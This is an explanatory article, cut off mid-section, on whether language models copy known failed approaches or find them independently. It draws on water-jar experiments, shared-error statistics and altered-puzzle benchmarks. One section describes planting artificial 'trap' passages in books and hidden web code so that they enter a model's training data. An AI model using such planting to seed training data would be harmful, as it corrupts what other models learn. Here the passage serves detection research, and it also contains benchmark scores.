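# Do language models repeat known failed approaches, and can copying be told from independent search?

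## What counts as a failed approach, copying and independent search

People now use language models to write software, attempt proofs and plan experiments. The strategy a model proposes for a new problem often resembles one that a person or another model has already tried, sometimes without success. The model may have learned the strategy from that earlier attempt and reproduced it, or it may have arrived at it independently. A model that repeats known failures wastes the time of whoever checks its work, and anyone who credits a model with a discovery needs to know that the idea did not come from a forgotten paper.

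### How a language model comes by an approach

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model receives a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the loss

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

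where xₜ is the token that actually stood at position t. The loss falls as the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A flawed proof on a mathematics forum and a sound one in a textbook are both just text to predict. If a later commenter pointed out the flaw, the model trains on that comment too and may come to connect the attempt with its refutation. But many failed attempts sit on the web with no such comment, and many others never reached print at all.

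In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The checker may be an answer key, a set of software tests or a program that verifies formal proofs. Training therefore makes failed strategies less probable only where the checker can detect the failure. An answer key gives full marks to a wrong argument that happens to end in the right number, and software tests pass code with a bug that none of them triggers. An open research question has no answer key, and it usually has no automatic check either unless someone has stated it in formal language.

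The trained model outputs only probabilities for the next token. A separate routine draws one token from them, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers call this sampling. The draw is usually partly random, so asking the same question ten times can produce several different strategies, and a single answer reveals little about how often the model would use that strategy.

The weights usually stay fixed while the model works. Its only other source of information is the context, which consists of the prompt, retrieved pages, tool results and its own earlier output. So a prior attempt, meaning a recorded earlier effort at the problem, can reach the model through the training data or the context. The second path matters a good deal for agents, which are language models that a program runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Each result goes back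 into the context, so over a long run an agent accumulates a record of its own prior attempts, including failures.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this text matters for search. It describes search as a chain of states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on. The solver chooses each step based on the last state and stops at the first state sₖ that passes a test, H(x, sₖ) = 1, so the number of steps can't be fixed in advance. A single pass through a transformer, the network design behind most language models, has a fixed depth and so cannot in general carry out a search of arbitrary length. A model that writes down intermediate results and reads them back can continue for as many steps as the problem requires. But a trace alone doesn't show that the model searched,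 since it can equally well contain a remembered solution written out in steps.

### Refuted, incomplete and misapplied

People call approaches "failed" in very different situations. An approach is refuted when someone has shown that it doesn't work for its intended problem. For about two thousand years, geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and unmarked ruler. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such construction exists, so a model that offers one is repeating a refuted approach.

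An incomplete approach made progress, stopped short of the goal and might still reach it. Richard Hamilton introduced Ricci flow in 1982, and it became the leading approach to the Poincaré conjecture, a question about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. It then stalled on singularities, places where the flow breaks down. Grigori Perelman got past them in 2002 and 2003. A machine that proposed Hamilton's approach in 1995 would have been right to repeat it, even though it had not yet succeeded.

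A misapplied strategy solves a familiar problem but fails on a changed version of it. For a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 3 and 4, Pythagoras's theorem gives 5 for the third side. If the angle between those two sides is narrowed to 60 degrees, the third side becomes √13, about 3.6, but someone working from habit still answers 5.

Part of a failed approach can still turn out to be useful. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that the proof as written was wrong. But Kempe's technique of swapping two colours along a chain of adjoining countries became part of the proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976. A model that brings up Kempe's chains may be repeating his mistake or using a sound technique, and a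 reader has to check the details to know which.

Most experiments on language models test misapplied strategies, because it is easy to alter a puzzle with a known answer. Far fewer test strategies that never worked. Results from one may not carry over to the other, because the two kinds of strategy appear differently in training text. A misapplied strategy appears many times, mostly as a success, while one that never worked, if anyone documented it, often appears next to the reason it fails.

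### Four routes to the same idea

A model asked to prove the four-colour theorem from scratch might produce Kempe's 1879 proof, including its error, for any of three reasons. It may have memorised the proof, meaning that some history of mathematics in the training data set it out and the weights hold enough of that text to reproduce it. Or the model may have learned from thousands of pages of graph theory to swap colours along a chain when a colouring gets stuck, without its weights holding any version of the proof. Or the proof may be in the context, because the user pasted it in or an agent fetched the page.

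The remaining possibility is that the problem itself leads solvers to Kempe's argument. Anyone who takes one country off the map, colours the rest and tries to put the country back will get stuck when its neighbours already use all four colours. Swapping colours to free one is a natural next move. Kempe's error went unnoticed for eleven years, which suggests that it is easy to make.

A general strategy learned from many texts is hard to classify because it has no single source. Nwadike and colleagues place something close to it between memorisation and reasoning, and call it comprehension. In their hypothetical example, a model that has seen three school-style mathematics questions may have to reason through the next one, while a model that has seen ten thousand can complete it by something like muscle memory, even if that exact question never appeared in its training data.

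### What would have happened otherwise

Copying here means producing an approach because a prior attempt was in the training data or the context, whether word for word or by analogy. Independent search means reaching an approach by generating and testing options, so that the model would have found it without the prior attempt. Both definitions depend on what the model would do without that attempt, so the obvious experiment is a removal test, which removes the suspected source and checks whether the approach still appears.

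Because sampling is random, the answer is a frequency. Suppose a model uses a certain approach in 60 of 100 runs when an earlier attempt is in its context, and in 10 of 100 when it is not. If those rates are accurate, at most 10 of the 60 runs would have used the approach anyway, so at least 50 used it because of the earlier attempt. For any one of the 60 runs, the experiment shows only that the probability of this is at least five in six.

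Two difficulties remain even with perfect data. The first is deciding which sources to remove. If thousands of pages teach a strategy, the model will still use it after a single textbook is removed, which makes the strategy look independent of that textbook. The model may stop using it if all of those pages are removed. A claim of copying therefore has to name its source or class of sources, and an approach that the model still uses after one source is removed may come from habit rather than search. The second difficulty is that a model can copy an approach from a page when it would have found the same approach unaided. Philosophers of causation call this pre-emption. A removal test shows that the approach did not depend on the page, but misses that the model took it from there in this run.

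A single solution can also mix copying and independent search. A model may take the overall plan of a proof from a paper and find the intermediate steps by trial. It may also start from a copied idea, find that it fails, and search for alternatives from there, as human researchers often do. In such cases it makes more sense to ask whether each part of the solution was copied than whether the whole was.

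### Luchins's water jars

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when studying people. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments on a simple arithmetic task. A participant has unlimited water and three unmarked jars, A, B and C, of known capacity, and must measure out a target amount. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 and a target of 100, the solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice. This leaves B − A − 2C, or 127 − 21 − 6 = 100.

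*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) describes the sequence of problems. The formula B − A − 2C solved all six practice problems. It also solved the next two test problems, but so did a much shorter method. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, both 49 − 23 − 6 and A − C give the answer. The formula failed on the ninth problem, which had jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. There it gives 76 − 28 − 6 = 42, while A − C gives 25. Luchins used the German word Einstellung, roughly "attitude" or "setting", for the fixation on a familiar method that this sequence produces.

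Shulman reports that in one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two test problems used the long formula. On the problem that the formula can't solve, popular retellings of the 1942 work give failure rates of 64% for trained people and 5% for people who had skipped the practice. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that many of the trained participants declared the problem insoluble, while untrained people solved it quickly. The untrained group serves as the counterfactual because it faced the same problem without the practice. The trained people who failed had misapplied a formula that had worked every time until then.

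A later replication, *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009), produced cleaner and somewhat milder results. In it, 81 American undergraduates received between 0 and 40 practice problems before the test.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two test problems | Solved the problem where the formula fails |
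|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

Most students missed the shortcut after a single practice problem, but outright failure became common only after 20 or more. Crooks and McNeil conclude that Luchins was wrong to claim that the amount of practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Their practised groups averaged only a dozen students each, so the individual percentages are rough. Still, the perfect scores after five and ten practice problems are hard to reconcile with the heavy failure that retellings attribute to the original study after about the same number of problems.

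Experts show the effect too. Bilalić and colleagues showed strong chess players a position with a well-known five-move win and a less familiar three-move win, and asked for the shortest. Half of the International Masters found the three-move win, compared with 18% of Masters, one rank below, and no Candidate Masters, the next rank down. When the experimenters moved one bishop so that the familiar win no longer worked, every player found the three-move win. But players who had first seen the version with the familiar win were slower, taking 78 seconds on average, against 37 for comparable players who had not.

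The players who missed the short win said that they had looked for one. Eye-tracking of another group of Candidate Masters showed that their gaze stayed on the squares that mattered for the familiar win while they believed they were searching for alternatives. An honest report of a search was therefore poor evidence that the player had searched, and the same may be true of a model's reasoning trace.

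People also go back to methods that have already failed them, which is closer to repeating a refuted approach. Bilalić and colleagues cite research on insight problems (puzzles that need a change of viewpoint) in which people still thought of a method that had constantly failed when they met the same problem again.

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea of Einstellung to language models, using quiz puzzles full of misleading clues, and other researchers have since altered familiar puzzles much as Luchins did. Luchins's control group is harder to reproduce. He set the practice problems himself and could always find people who had not done them. Outsiders cannot inspect most of the text used to train a commercial model, and there is rarely a second version of the model trained on everything except the suspected source.

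## When does a resemblance show copying?

Without a removal test, an investigator can only compare the prior attempt with the model's solution. Some similarities are weak evidence of copying. If both solve a quadratic equation by completing the square, they may simply be following a standard method. Copying becomes a much better explanation if both also lose a minus sign in the fourth line and recover it in the ninth, because nothing in the problem leads a solver to do that.

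### Manuscripts, exams and maps

Editors of ancient texts have long relied on this difference. Most ancient works survive only in handwritten copies of copies, so editors try to work out which manuscripts descend from which. Two manuscripts may agree on the right word because the author wrote it. If they leave out the same line or contain the same nonsense word, they probably share an ancestor. The German philologist Paul Maas added that the error must be one that two scribes would be unlikely to make independently. Scribes often skipped from one word to the next occurrence of the same word and left out everything in between, so a shared gap of that kind is weak evidence of a shared ancestor.

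A shared error doesn't show who copied whom. Manuscript A may come from B, B from A, or both from a lost third manuscript. Some scribes also worked from several manuscripts at once, which editors call contamination, so no simple family tree fits their copies. A language model learns from millions of documents, so its output is an extreme case of contamination.

Examiners apply the same reasoning to multiple-choice tests. One index, described in *Using Selected Indices to Monitor Cheating on Multiple-Choice Exams*, is the number of "exact errors in common" (questions on which two students chose the same wrong option) divided by the number of questions they answered differently. Eight shared errors and four differences give an index of 2. Harpp, Hogan and Jennings reported in 1996, after analysing well over 100 exams, that a value of about 1 or more was a powerful sign of cheating. They limited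 this claim to exams with about 30 or more questions and a class average below 80%, and to pairs of students with at least six exact errors in common.

Examiners can also check how tempting a wrong option was by looking at the rest of the class. If half the students chose it, two neighbours who chose it are not suspicious. Linacre (1992), in *Catching Copiers*, still calls for a separate investigation, warning that statistics cannot prove copying because copying is only one cause of very similar answers. For example, two friends might have studied from the same faulty notes.

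Mapmakers went further and planted errors on purpose. In the 1920s the American firm General Drafting put an invented hamlet called Agloe at a dirt-road junction in New York State, making the name from two employees' initials. Agloe later appeared on a map by its rival Rand McNally. According to the cartographer Frank Brown, Rand McNally replied that the name came from county records, which listed a business there. By then a fishing lodge had taken the name. The lodge's owners probably got it from General Drafting's map, but once they were using it, a rival could pick it up without copying that map.

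### The odds of copying

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts numbers on this reasoning. Write C for copying, I for independent search and E for the shared error. In odds form the rule is

P(C | E) / P(I | E) = [P(C) / P(I)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | I)].

The first bracket is the odds of copying before anyone looks at the error. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how often copiers produce the error divided by how often independent solvers do.

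Suppose the prior probability of copying is 10%, a copier repeats the error 80% of the time, and an independent solver makes it 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. Of 1,000 solutions, 100 would be copies, and 80 of those would contain the error. Of the 900 independent solutions, 18 would contain it. Copies would make up 80 of the 98 solutions with the error, so finding the error raises the probability of copying from 10% to about 82%.

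The result depends heavily on how often independent solvers make the mistake, as the table shows with the other two numbers held fixed.

| Independent solvers who make the error | Likelihood ratio | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 160 | 95% |
| 2% | 40 | 82% |
| 20% | 4 | 31% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 15% |

If half of independent solvers make an error, copiers can be at most twice as likely to make it, so the ratio can't exceed 2. Correct steps usually have ratios in this range. If 95% of copiers and 90% of independent solvers use a certain lemma, finding it in both texts raises the probability of copying from 10% to only 10.5%.

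Kempe's mistake in his attempted proof of the four-colour theorem is easy to make independently, so a model's repeating it may be only weak evidence of copying. Repeating a feature with no mathematical purpose, such as Kempe's choice of letters for the regions, would be stronger evidence.

The probability of copying also depends on the prior. With a prior of 1%, the ratio of 40 gives a probability of only 29%. A reasonable prior depends on whether the earlier attempt was on the web before the model's training data was collected, how widely it circulated, and whether the model could search for it. The absence of an error is evidence against copying. In the example, a solution without the error has only a 2% chance of being a copy. But a strong model may correct mistakes as it copies, in which case their absence is much weaker evidence.

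### What goes wrong with language models

To test whether a language model copied a prior attempt, an investigator would ideally compare it with similar models that never trained on that attempt or anything derived from it, but such models are rarely available. Human solvers are a poor substitute, because models can strongly prefer particular wrong answers for no obvious reason. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o nine three-option questions without the passages they were based on, and asked each one 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. An investigator who assumed that wrong guesses were spread evenly over the options would badly underestimate how often this model makes those errors.

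Repeated runs of the same model aren't independent solvers either. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors by copies of the same model had an average correlation of ρ = 0.68 on forecasting questions. By the usual formula, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. If all ten make the same mistake, that shows the model is prone to it, but not whether the tendency came from the prior attempt.

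Errors within one solution also depend on each other. Suppose two solutions share a wrong number and the wrong total that follows from it. Anyone who makes the first error then makes the second, whether or not they copied, so the second has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the first has a ratio of 40, the probability of copying stays at 82%. Two independent errors with a ratio of 40 each would have a combined ratio of 1,600 and raise the probability above 99%. Because errors can depend on each other in this way, a long list of them may contain only one or two useful pieces of evidence.

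The formula considers only two explanations, copying from one particular attempt and independent search, but there are others. Two models may share a mistake because both were trained on the same textbook, or because one was trained on text that the other generated. Like the two manuscripts descended from a lost third, they would share an error although neither copied the other directly.

### Models that make the same mistakes

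Shared errors are common among models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on the second, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable.

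One pair stood out because the two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the models. Under the examiners' rule, this much agreement would point strongly to a common origin, though what that origin was can't be determined from the answers alone.

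Newer models still often choose the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98% of the questions.

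In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two forecasters who said "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since their errors would depend only on the outcomes.

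Multiple-choice results have a related weakness, because some wrong options tempt almost everyone and some options marked wrong are actually correct. Bradley examined seven questions from a well-known test on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In six of them, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Manrique and colleagues also found ambiguous wording and contested legal doctrine among their hardest questions. Faulty questions may partly explain why better models agree more on their errors, since such questions will make up a larger share of those the models miss.

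In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter chance rate. They ran 38 models five times each on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs still scored about 0.14 on average. They also used a file-compression program to measure how alike the models' free-form writing was. The pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.17, against 0.09 for the least alike, which fits the idea that models with similar habits make similar mistakes. But the score also rises when two models merely fail on the same questions, and the chance rate doesn't adjust for differences in question difficulty.

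Differences in question difficulty can make unconnected models agree more often than their accuracy predicts. Suppose two such models answer every easy question correctly and every hard one wrongly, on a test with equal numbers of each. Both score 50%, so a calculation based on accuracy alone predicts that they will be right or wrong together on half the questions, but they are right or wrong together on all of them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data from both leaderboards, allowing for how difficult each question was and how attractive each answer option was. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

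In their next experiment, Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, and those models seemed to have almost no excess agreement. The excess appeared once they added models from other companies. In a group of similar models, a question they all get wrong because they learned the same mistake from the same source looks just like a hard question. They conclude that they can't tell whether the leaderboard models err independently or are too alike for the method to detect the dependence.

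The same problem arises when researchers use other models to estimate how often independent solvers make an error. If those models all trained on the same failed proof, its mistake will look like one that solvers often make independently, and the copying will go undetected. An estimate from human solvers can instead be too low, because models may easily make a mistake on their own that humans rarely make.

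### Planting a mark in advance

An author can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting the evidence before training, as the makers of Agloe did. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, did this while their partners trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens. They generated artificial passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted one into each of 7,500 public-domain books, at random places and up to 1,000 times. They generated more passages in the same way and kept them out of the training data. The researchers could use these controls to measure how the model scores text it has never seen, a baseline that investigators usually lack.

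Once the model was trained, the researchers divided its loss on each passage by a second model's loss. A low ratio suggests that the first model was trained on the passage. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen trap has a lower ratio than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance.

| Length of trap | Inserted once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
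| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long passages repeated very often left a clear trace. Unusual wording made the trace clearer, and for the longest and most repeated traps, the figure rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable text to about 0.8 for the strangest. Even at the best average in the table, a control looks more familiar than a trap about one time in four, so a single trap would not justify an accusation of copying. The model was also small for the amount of text it was trained on, and larger models tend to memorise more.

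Few authors would print the same strange paragraph 1,000 times in a book, but web publishers can hide one in a page's code. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler collected a trap hidden this way. Developers who remove repeated passages from training data would delete most of the copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a variant that uses slightly different versions of a trap instead of exact repeats.

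Detecting a trap shows that the model trained on the document, but not that the model took a strategy from it. To show that, an author would have to plant a distinctive false step in the argument itself and check whether it reappears in the model's solutions, as a known bug can reappear in generated code. Few researchers would want to publish false mathematics to run this test.

### Sincere belief in one's own originality

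People don't reliably remember where their ideas came from, so asking the solver isn't a dependable way to detect copying. In 1989 the psychologist Alan Brown and his student Dana Murphy had people take turns naming members of a category. Afterwards the participants tried to recall their own answers and to think of new ones. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), they claimed other people's ideas as their own in 3 to 9% of cases, an error psychologists call cryptomnesia.

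The rate of plagiarism depends on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in a puzzle, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. The review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013) favours an explanation based on source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from. A person can remember an idea well and still forget who had it. In later experiments, people also made the opposite mistake, crediting their own ideas to their partners.

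These were all short laboratory tasks, so the percentages may not apply to a mathematician who has worked on a proof for months. Even so, a denial of copying is weak evidence. Someone who copied without knowing it will deny it as sincerely as someone who worked alone, so for that kind of copying the denial's likelihood ratio in the odds formula is close to 1. A language model's claim to have found an approach unaided deserves similar caution, because ordinary training leaves no record in the weights of what the model learned from which document.

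## Experiments with altered problems

Luchins taught people a formula for measuring water with jars, then gave them problems that it couldn't solve. Researchers can skip the teaching with language models, because training data already contains many well-known puzzles and their solutions. They change a few words of a puzzle so that the usual solution no longer works, then compare a model's answers to the two versions. If the model solves the original but fails on the altered version, and its working still follows the usual solution, it has probably misapplied a strategy from training.

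### Small edits and large losses

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, altered puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychology test whose questions tempt people into quick wrong answers. In one puzzle, the number of people with a virus doubles every day, and the virus reaches a whole city in six days. It reaches half the city in five, because the number doubles on the sixth day. In the altered version, the number rises by the same amount each day, so if the virus reaches everyone in six days, it reaches half in three. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, averaged 86.8% on the original puzzles of this kind and 12.5% on the altered ones. About half of the errors repeated the original solution in full, including the answer.

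Average accuracy fell most, from 99.1% to 1.5%, on puzzles in which the prices of two items add up to a total. The altered versions use distances to two places that share part of the route, so adding the distances counts the shared stretch twice. In 95.9% of the errors, the model had just added the two distances. A third kind of puzzle is about how much a group of workers produces. Ma and colleagues changed these puzzles to be about how far a group of people walks together, which doesn't depend on the size of the group. In 52.8% of the errors, the model still used the number of people in its calculation.

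For comparison, five researchers from the same laboratory each answered a fifth of the problems. Their accuracy fell by 14% on the shared-route puzzles and rose on the other two kinds. This shows that people can solve the altered puzzles, but the group was too small and unrepresentative to estimate how often people in general would be misled by them.

Ma and colleagues repeated the test on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Changing only the numbers in the original growth puzzles had sharply lowered the older models' scores but did not affect o1-preview's. However, o1-preview averaged only 10.0% on the puzzles that needed a new method.

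Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built RoR-Bench, a larger test in Chinese with 158 pairs of text puzzles and 57 pairs of picture puzzles, mostly at primary-school level. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300 / (60 + 70) hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The table gives the percentage of text puzzles that each model solved, for some of the models tested. For the last two columns, the researchers added an instruction to follow the literal wording.

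| Model | Original | Altered | Original, with instruction | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 |

Models that reason at length did better on the originals but hardly any better on the altered versions. The average score on the picture puzzles fell by 35 points.

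### Does the model take the change for a typing error?

Someone who types a famous puzzle with one word wrong usually wants the answer to the original. A model that gives that answer may have noticed the change and corrected it as a mistake.

The instruction in the table tested this objection by telling the model that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that it should answer them exactly as written. Across all the models, it narrowed the gap between scores on the altered and original puzzles only from 52 points to 47. For o1 and GPT-4.5, scores on the altered puzzles rose by about 11 points, so silent correction may explain a sizable minority of their errors.

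The instruction also almost halved Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered puzzles, because models began to quibble. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of fairness and wouldn't give a definite answer. A model could also ignore the instruction and keep correcting supposed errors, so the test can't rule out the objection. The objection is most plausible for the 32 altered text puzzles that have no solution, since an impossible puzzle looks like a misprint. When a puzzle was unsolvable, many models, including DeepSeek-R1, recognised this less than 10% of the time.

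Translation can also make an altered puzzle ambiguous. The Chinese wording of the car problem clearly has the cars driving apart. The English version in the paper has them "travel in the opposite directions", which could also describe two cars about to meet. Yan and colleagues report that o1 failed the English version as well, but the ambiguous wording could reasonably excuse that failure.

### Altered, or only harder?

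An altered problem may also be harder than the original, so a lower score needn't mean that the model reused the old method. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American school competition problems, and had doctoral students write two variants of each. The first used a simple edit, which changes the answer but leaves the original method valid. The second used a hard edit, which makes that method fail while changing about as little text.

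OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the original problems, 95.0% of the simple edits and 78.5% of the hard ones. GPT-4o solved 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. All 18 models did worse on the hard edits than on the originals. o1-mini's drop on the hard edits can't have come merely from seeing a familiar problem with different details, since it did as well on the simple edits as on the originals. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from inserting an irrelevant sentence containing a number into school word problems. OpenAI's o3 fell only from 97.4% to 95.7%, though several small open models lost about ten points.

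However, Huang and colleagues say they designed the hard edits to be more difficult, so someone has to read the solutions to find out how many of the errors came from the old method.

In the original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten. In ten of these, the three sit together, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

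In the altered version, the three present in a specific order. The task is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. Order now matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible selections. The second presenter must sit in the middle. There are ten choices for that person, and the two neighbours can present first and third in two ways, so the probability is 20/720 = 1/36. A solver who notices that the three must sit together but then goes back to the familiar calculation gets 1/12, which wrongly includes cases where the person in the middle presents first or last.

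Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this problem right in 10 of 20 attempts. Three of the ten wrong answers came from reducing the problem to the original one, so most errors had another cause, even though this example was chosen to illustrate the effect.

A second example looks more like copying. The original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy an equation, while the altered version changes the equation and asks for the smallest, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini answered "10 and 13", which are all the solutions to the altered equation. It had solved that equation correctly but answered the original's question, which wasn't in the prompt. Nothing in the altered problem leads a solver to list every solution. Still, competitions ask for all values so often that the habit may not come from this particular problem.

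Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. These shares are imprecise because the sample is small. A count of 8 in 20 would not be surprising if the true share for o1-mini were anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

When a model fails an altered problem that is easier than the original, greater difficulty can't be the reason. The virus puzzle with steady growth is one such problem, and Princeton researchers have since built a test from problems like it.

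### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 30 riddles from the internet and on a version of each with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Each model answered all 60 questions ten times with extended reasoning switched off, and 100 people answered six questions each.

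The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while the people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick that was no longer there.

The researchers also measured how well each model had memorised each riddle. They gave it the first 40% of the words and asked it to continue the text exactly. The last column of the table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost word for word.

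| | Genuine riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the better it did on that riddle and the worse it did on the altered twin. Each standard deviation of recall multiplied the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by 1.43 on the genuine riddle and by 0.76 on the altered twin. Starting from the average scores, an increase of that size would raise accuracy on a genuine riddle from about 85% to 89% and lower it on the altered twin from about 51% to 44%.

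Of the experiments with altered problems, this one comes closest to linking an error to a remembered solution, but it shows only a correlation and doesn't test whether the error disappears when the remembered solution is removed. The correlation also fits the explanation that the model takes the alteration for a typing error, because the better a model knows the original problem, the more reasonable it is to assume that the user meant to type it. The researchers didn't test an instruction to read the question literally.

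Memorisation also doesn't determine whether a model solves the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the same share of riddles, yet Gemini solved three times as many of the altered ones. So a model can memorise the usual answer and still avoid giving it when it no longer applies. Newer or stronger models don't do this reliably, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did twice as well on the altered riddles as the much larger Opus. The gap might be quite different with extended reasoning switched on.

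Some altered riddles have more than one valid answer. For example, "The horse is called Sunday, and he left on Monday" is a strange explanation of the cowboy's trip, but it fits the question. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle, but after seeing the responses they added other valid ones, including this one. The results above use the wider list, so the models got credit for some answers that kept the trick. The gap between genuine and altered riddles was larger under the original, stricter scoring.

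The comparison with people is limited because the researchers excluded responses from people who already knew the riddle, whereas the models had been trained on many of the riddles. The remaining participants were like the untrained group in Luchins's experiment. Their results show that the altered riddles are easy for people who aren't in the habit of giving the old answer. People who know a riddle by heart may also give that answer before they finish reading, so a fair test of whether people are more flexible than models would need participants who had learned the originals.

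### Making the problem less familiar by degrees

Researchers can also compare sets of problems that differ in how familiar they are, instead of altering one problem. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 chess positions. A third of the positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from playing ten random legal moves for each side. The researchers created the rest by placing the pieces on the board at random, so these positions would hardly ever arise in a real game.

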